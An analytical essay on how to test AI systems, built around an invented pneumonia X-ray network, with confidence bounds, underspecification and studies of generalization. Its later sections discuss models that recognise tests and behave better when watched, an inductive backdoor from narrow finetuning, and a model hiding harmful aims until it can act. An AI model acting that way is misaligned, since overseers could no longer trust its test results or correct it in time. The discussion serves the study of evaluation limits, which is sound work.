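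Freiesleben seems right that success alone does not show that a system uses human concepts. ResNet-50 did well on ImageNet while relying on texture, and the most accurate networks predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons less well than some less accurate ones. But his argument does not rule out convergence, and the chess concepts in AlphaZero show that it can happen without human examples. Researchers have to check case by case, and even then the answer may be unclear. For example, the ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's came to agree with the network more often, but the network may combine the differences they learned to see in another way, or rely mostly on something else.

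## What each view implies for testing AI systems

A tester usually has to judge a network without knowing which features it uses or whether they match any human concept. The three views differ on what counts as a mistake, so the tester should look for different things under each.

### What counts as an error

Take a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and four patients who all turn out to have the disease when doctors give them a more detailed scan. (The patients are invented.)

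| | Network's answer | What radiologists see in the same X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pneumonia | Nothing wrong |
| Ben | No pneumonia | Nothing wrong |
| Carla | No pneumonia | Obvious pneumonia |
| David | Pneumonia | Obvious pneumonia |

On the naturalist view, an error is an answer that no competent person would give on the same evidence. The network therefore fails on Ana and Carla, while its answer about Ben is excusable. On the predictive view, an error is any answer that doesn't match the facts, so the network fails on Ben and Carla and does well on Ana.

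David's case looks fine on both views, but the network could have answered "pneumonia" because his X-ray has traces of a portable machine, which the hospital uses for its sickest patients. On the artefact view, a tester can't credit the network for Ana or David until someone finds out where the feature behind each answer comes from.

The naturalist verdict on Ana seems harsh because the network found a disease that doctors had missed, which the tester knows only from a second scan. Most patients never have one, and without it Ana's result would look the same as a false alarm. A more reasonable naturalist would treat such answers as a reason to investigate.

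Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that the label a network gives an adversarial example may be correct even when it looks like a plain error. First, image networks have to choose a label from a list, even for a picture that resembles nothing in particular, while a person can decline to answer. An inkblot may look like a duck without appearing to be one. A network that labels the inkblot "duck" may have judged the resemblance much as people do, but nobody trained it to distinguish looking like a duck from appearing to be one. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find that kind of distinction hard. Second, the features behind the label may be predictive, in which case people might overlook them only because their perception is less acute.

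This is convincing for meaningless patterns, because there is no fact for the label to match, but less so for altered photographs. Changing the pixels of a healthy patient's X-ray does not give her pneumonia, so the answer "pneumonia" is false on the predictive view too. However, a good rule can produce a false answer. A shopkeeper who checks the watermark and accepts an excellent forgery is wrong about the banknote, but checking watermarks is still sensible. Testers should therefore ask separately whether an answer is true and whether the rule that produced it works on ordinary cases.

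Buckner also warns against comparing machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". In an X-ray test, for example, radiologists might have the patient's history and earlier X-rays and be free to answer "unclear", while the network has one X-ray and is limited to yes or no. Some of the difference in their answers would then come from the unequal test conditions.

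### Comparing the network with radiologists

A naturalist would start by checking whether the network makes the same mistakes as people. According to a seminar abstract from Umeå University, researchers who want evidence that two systems work by the same type of mechanism look at the pattern of failures as well as successes.

Suppose the network and a radiologist each get 900 of 1,000 X-rays right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 810 and both wrong on about 10, so they would match on 82% of the pictures by luck. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 to count only agreement beyond this level. If the two actually match on 94%, the score is

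$$\frac{0.94 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.67,$$

where 0 is what luck would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The network and the radiologist would then share 70 of their 100 mistakes instead of 10.

In a perturbation test, the tester changes one thing in an X-ray and checks how the system's answer changes. The answer should stay the same if the tester brightens the picture slightly or moves the letters that mark left and right, but it should change if the tester blends in a cloudy patch from a sick patient's lung. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive and point out that they can expose a particular fault that an average score would hide.

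The last part of the plan uses concept probes, small classifiers that predict a named concept, such as "fluid around the lung", from the network's internal numbers. To check that the network uses the information, the tester should also erase it and see whether the diagnosis changes, as in the experiments on verbs that Millière and Buckner describe.

Another common method builds the picture that most strongly activates one unit inside the network. One network's units seemed to respond to "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", and Buckner notes that researchers got similarly strange pictures when they applied the method to neurons in a living monkey. So an odd picture should not count against a network in this test, although some people took the "pig-snails" and "camel-birds" as a sign that networks perceive the world in an alien way.

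This plan would miss patients like Ben, whose pneumonia neither the network nor the radiologists can find. It favors a network that misses the same cases as the radiologists, which is likely if developers used radiologists' reports as training labels. It would also count against a network that had found a real but unfamiliar sign, like the signs of sex in the retina. Perturbation tests cover only the changes that somebody thought to make.

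The human standard for the concept probes is also uncertain, because psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own decisions often leave out the real causes. A radiologist may sincerely report that she based her decision on the edge of the heart when something else determined it. Buckner therefore separates what caused a decision from what justifies it. A probe helps identify the cause, while a radiologist's stated reasons mostly help with the justification.

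### Counting correct diagnoses at each hospital

Someone who accepts any predictive feature would spend the money on finding out who really has pneumonia. The hospitals would install the finished network and record its answers for six months without showing them to doctors. They would then compare the answers with diagnoses based on something other than the X-ray, such as a detailed scan or a laboratory test. Doctors mostly order those for patients they suspect are ill, so the hospitals would also have to scan a random sample of the others to learn about patients like Ben.

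Each hospital needs its own result, but a small one may have too few patients for the result to be useful. If a large hospital has 200 patients with pneumonia in the six months and the network finds 180 of them, or 90%, its true detection rate there is probably between about 85% and 94%. If a small clinic has 20 such patients and the network finds 18, also 90%, the plausible range is about 68% to 99%, so the clinic could not tell an excellent network from one that misses almost a third of cases.

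Of the three plans, only this one directly measures what patients need. It would catch a shortcut that had already stopped working at one of the hospitals, even if no one could name the shortcut.

A shortcut that still works would pass a silent trial. While the hospital goes on using portable machines for its sickest patients, a network that relies on traces of those machines will be marked correct on patients like David. The tester could check how well the network ranks patients from the same ward, but only after suspecting that the ward matters. The result also holds only for an unknown length of time. If the hospital buys portable machines for routine use next year, the network may start to raise false alarms that nobody could have predicted from the six months of records. Finally, a silent trial can't show what happens once doctors see the answers and change whom they treat.

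### Finding out where the feature comes from

On the artefact view, the tester first has to find out what produces the pattern the network uses. One way is Buckner's triangulation, in which the tester retrains networks with several designs on the same X-rays and checks whether only one gives David a high score.

The tester would then vary the suspected feature. Doctors can't X-ray the same patient on six machines because of the radiation, but they can use a phantom, a model of a human chest that technicians use to check their equipment. Suppose the network gives the phantom a 3% chance of pneumonia on the fixed machine and 20% on the portable one. The phantom is the same, so the difference must come from the equipment or how the technicians used it. The developers could then correct for the difference, or remove it from the pictures and retrain the network on them.

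The retraining part is hard to interpret because a tester can't be sure that the designs differ enough for triangulation to work. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) points out that researchers have no good way to describe how the biases of two designs differ, apart from training both and comparing the results.

A phantom does not have pneumonia, so scanning one can't show how equipment and disease interact. More importantly, this plan does not measure accuracy, since a network could avoid relying on artefacts and still be bad at finding pneumonia. The plan is also expensive, and a hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it.

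### Three thousand cases without a failure

Suppose the network passes. How much this shows depends on the number of cases and where they came from.

No real network finds every case of pneumonia, so consider a rarer failure, missing a case as obvious as Carla's. The tester collects 3,000 obvious cases and the network misses none. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

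$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If the network missed more than about one obvious case in 1,000, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through about 3,000 cases without a miss. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a bound of one in a million would take about three million cases without a miss.

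The cases have to be independent. If the 3,000 X-rays come from 300 patients with ten pictures each, and the network tends to be right about all of a patient's pictures or none of them, the test provides little more information than 300 independent cases would. The bound then rises to about 1%.

The bound also requires later cases to come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 pictures came from portable machines. The bound for those machines is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or about 9.5%. A ward that uses only portable machines could therefore have a network that misses almost one obvious case in ten, even though it passed the test of 3,000 without a failure. The calculation gives no bound for a kind of machine that was not in the test.

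### Equal scores, different networks

Even if developers test a network honestly on many cases, the results may not hold for another network trained the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways that matter.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, infections grow by about 0.2 a day, and with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ they grow by the same amount. But the share of people infected at the peak is

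$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}, \quad \text{where } R = \beta D,$$

if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start. This gives about 30% of the population in the first case and 4.5% in the second. In the researchers' own simulations, forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which forecast they got depended on the value from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

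The researchers found the same problem in image networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random numbers, and gave 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, different random numbers in the last stage of training. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

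| | Ordinary photographs | Pixelated | Contrast altered | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also did little to help predict its score on distorted ones. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar average scores but made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

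Medical networks varied too. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease, using pictures from four types of camera. On those cameras, two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities, so that when either gave a 70% chance of disease, about the same share of patients had it. On a fifth type of camera, their probabilities differed markedly. Among ten copies of a network for skin conditions, accuracy for some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, although the samples were small and the researchers call that result exploratory.

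Researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Each version's judgments correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated jobs such as "doctor" and "nurse" with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Developers who checked only the sentence-similarity score could have released a version at either end of that range.

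A hospital should test the exact network it will use, and test it again if the developer retrains it, even with the same data and design.

Underspecification also makes the naturalist's advice easier to follow. In the coloured-digit example, a network had to give up accuracy on the training settings to rely on shape. But when many networks score equally well, developers can choose one that relies on features people recognise without losing accuracy on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues expect this to be possible in many tasks, because the relevant parts of the input often contain enough information to give the right answer. For those tasks, developers can follow both the naturalist and predictive views, though it is difficult to find the right network among those with equal scores.

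### The model that learned old bird names

Testers of language models face a wider version of this problem, because people can ask a language model about anything. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave a language model extra training on examples that used outdated names for bird species. Afterwards, it often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

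The rules "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would" fit the training examples equally well, so the model's earlier training must have influenced which one it applied to new cases. Testing the model on held-out bird names could not have shown which rule it was using.

The broader rule is also natural to people. A reader who saw the list of names might well guess that it came from an old book. So a tester who checked only whether the model was using a recognisable concept would have found one, but not the one the training was meant to teach. Testers can address this by asking questions far from the topic of the training, but they can't ask about every topic.

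More varied training data should help. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer trained on varied data learned to find information by its content, which also worked in new situations, while one trained on uniform data learned a shortcut based on position, which did not. Their theory predicts a sudden switch from the shortcut to the content-based method as variety increases. The bird names led to a rule that was too broad rather than a shortcut that was too narrow, but in both cases the examples were uniform, so the learner's own bias determined what it learned.

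Testers who can look inside a model can also examine what training changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal numbers before and after extra training on a narrow topic. An AI agent given this comparison identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model, and identified specific details over 30 times better. This suits the artefact view, since the tester doesn't have to guess which question would reveal the change. But mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most traces of the narrow training, so the method may work much less well on models trained in the usual, more varied way.

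### Systems that recognise a test

Goodman called a thing "grue" if it was examined before a certain time and is green, or was not examined before then and is blue. A system that behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise fits the same pattern. Evidence from tests the system recognises equally supports "this system behaves well" and "this system behaves well only when it recognises a test".

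Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. He calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on anything correlated with being in a test, even if the signal is unreliable and the system has no plan. An X-ray network would count if it did better on test pictures because they came from an archive with its own file format. If one system follows the intended norms everywhere, and another responds identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere, both produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. If systems of the second kind are possible, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't establish that a system is aligned, meaning that it would follow the intended norms in all situations.

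In Santos-Grueiro's account, tests can reveal violations and measure how a system behaves under test conditions, but they can't show on their own that the behaviour does not depend on those conditions.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test but never when it does. In 3,000 tests, about 30 go unrecognised, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is $(1 - 0.01 \times 0.05)^{3000}$, or about 22%. A tester who saw none would report an upper bound of 0.1%, while the true rate in ordinary use would be 5%, which is 50 times higher. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would never reveal the misbehaviour.

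Models can already recognise many tests. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in their comparison, could distinguish tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.92 on the same task. Much more capable models have come out since, and they may well score higher.

There is less evidence about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test than about whether they can recognise one. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described experiments that weakened the model's internal signals associated with being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that recognition affected its behaviour to some extent, although changing these signals can have other effects too.

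The experiment also shows how this problem differs from grue. Nothing inside an emerald indicates whether anyone has examined it, but if a model's behaviour depends on recognising tests, something in the model must carry that information, and researchers may be able to find it and change it. Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by taking cases from ordinary use, or they can monitor ordinary use. Monitoring avoids the problem if the model can't tell when anyone is checking, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

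### Arvan's argument against alignment testing

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues for a much stronger conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, that no testing could ever show that a language model is aligned.

1. People can give a language model an unlimited number of prompts and put it in an unlimited number of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is in effect infinite.
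2. Researchers can observe its behaviour and its internal workings in only a tiny share of those situations.
3. For any aligned function that fits these observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit them equally well.
4. So researchers can't reliably find out that a model is aligned before it does harm.

He compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and to lie after that. Both rules fit all the evidence from before that date. That date has passed, but any future date would work as well. He thinks studying a model's internal workings does not help, because researchers also have to interpret those from a limited set of observations.

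The third step is true, but Goodman's riddle shows that it is true of everything people learn from experience. Past inspections of a bridge fit both "this bridge holds lorries" and "this bridge holds lorries until next Tuesday". If the existence of infinitely many rival rules were enough to invalidate a test, engineers could not rely on a bridge and doctors could not rely on aspirin.

The argument would also defeat Arvan's own remedy. He proposes to control AI as societies control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works comes from the past too, so it also fits the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next year.

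Arvan needs a reason to think that the misaligned functions are likely, and counting them does not provide one, because training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews signs that neural networks tend towards functions with short descriptions, though it is unclear how far this tendency extends in practice. A rule with an exception for one midnight takes longer to describe than the rule without the exception. Logic alone cannot establish this reply, because *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that a suitable choice of language can make either description the shorter one. But researchers can investigate empirically which functions a given type of network tends to learn.

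Arvan has a better argument, which does not depend on infinity: a model with harmful aims might best achieve them by hiding them until it was strong enough to act on them. Training could favour such behaviour, because developers penalise only the misbehaviour they notice. Nothing comparable would favour a grue-like rule that changes at one particular midnight. Hidden misbehaviour is therefore a more serious possibility than such a rule, but it also gives researchers something definite to look for, such as internal signs that a model is treating tests differently from ordinary use.

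He is also right that some situations are missing from every test. No language model has ever had control of a country's infrastructure, so researchers can only simulate that and hope the results carry over. The statistics give no bound in such cases, just as they give none for an X-ray machine that produced none of the 3,000 X-rays. Engineers handle untested loads with a theory of materials that has worked for many other structures. Researchers have no comparable theory of what networks do in unfamiliar situations, so the comparison with bridges helps less.

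How much this matters depends on what people want a test to establish. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a definition under which a program is misaligned if it commits a violation on even one possible input. No finite number of successful tests can establish alignment in that sense, just as no number of green emeralds can prove that all emeralds are green. Hospitals ask less of doctors and drugs, requiring only that failures be rare enough in the cases they expect and that there be some way to notice and correct them.

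For some systems, a low failure rate is not enough. A model that handles a million requests a day and fails on 0.1% of them fails 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if one of them could shut down a power grid. When the stakes are that high, Arvan's advice to rely on outside controls is sensible, even though his proof fails. Requiring a person's approval for some actions also relies on induction, but it can still prevent harm when the tester is wrong about the system.
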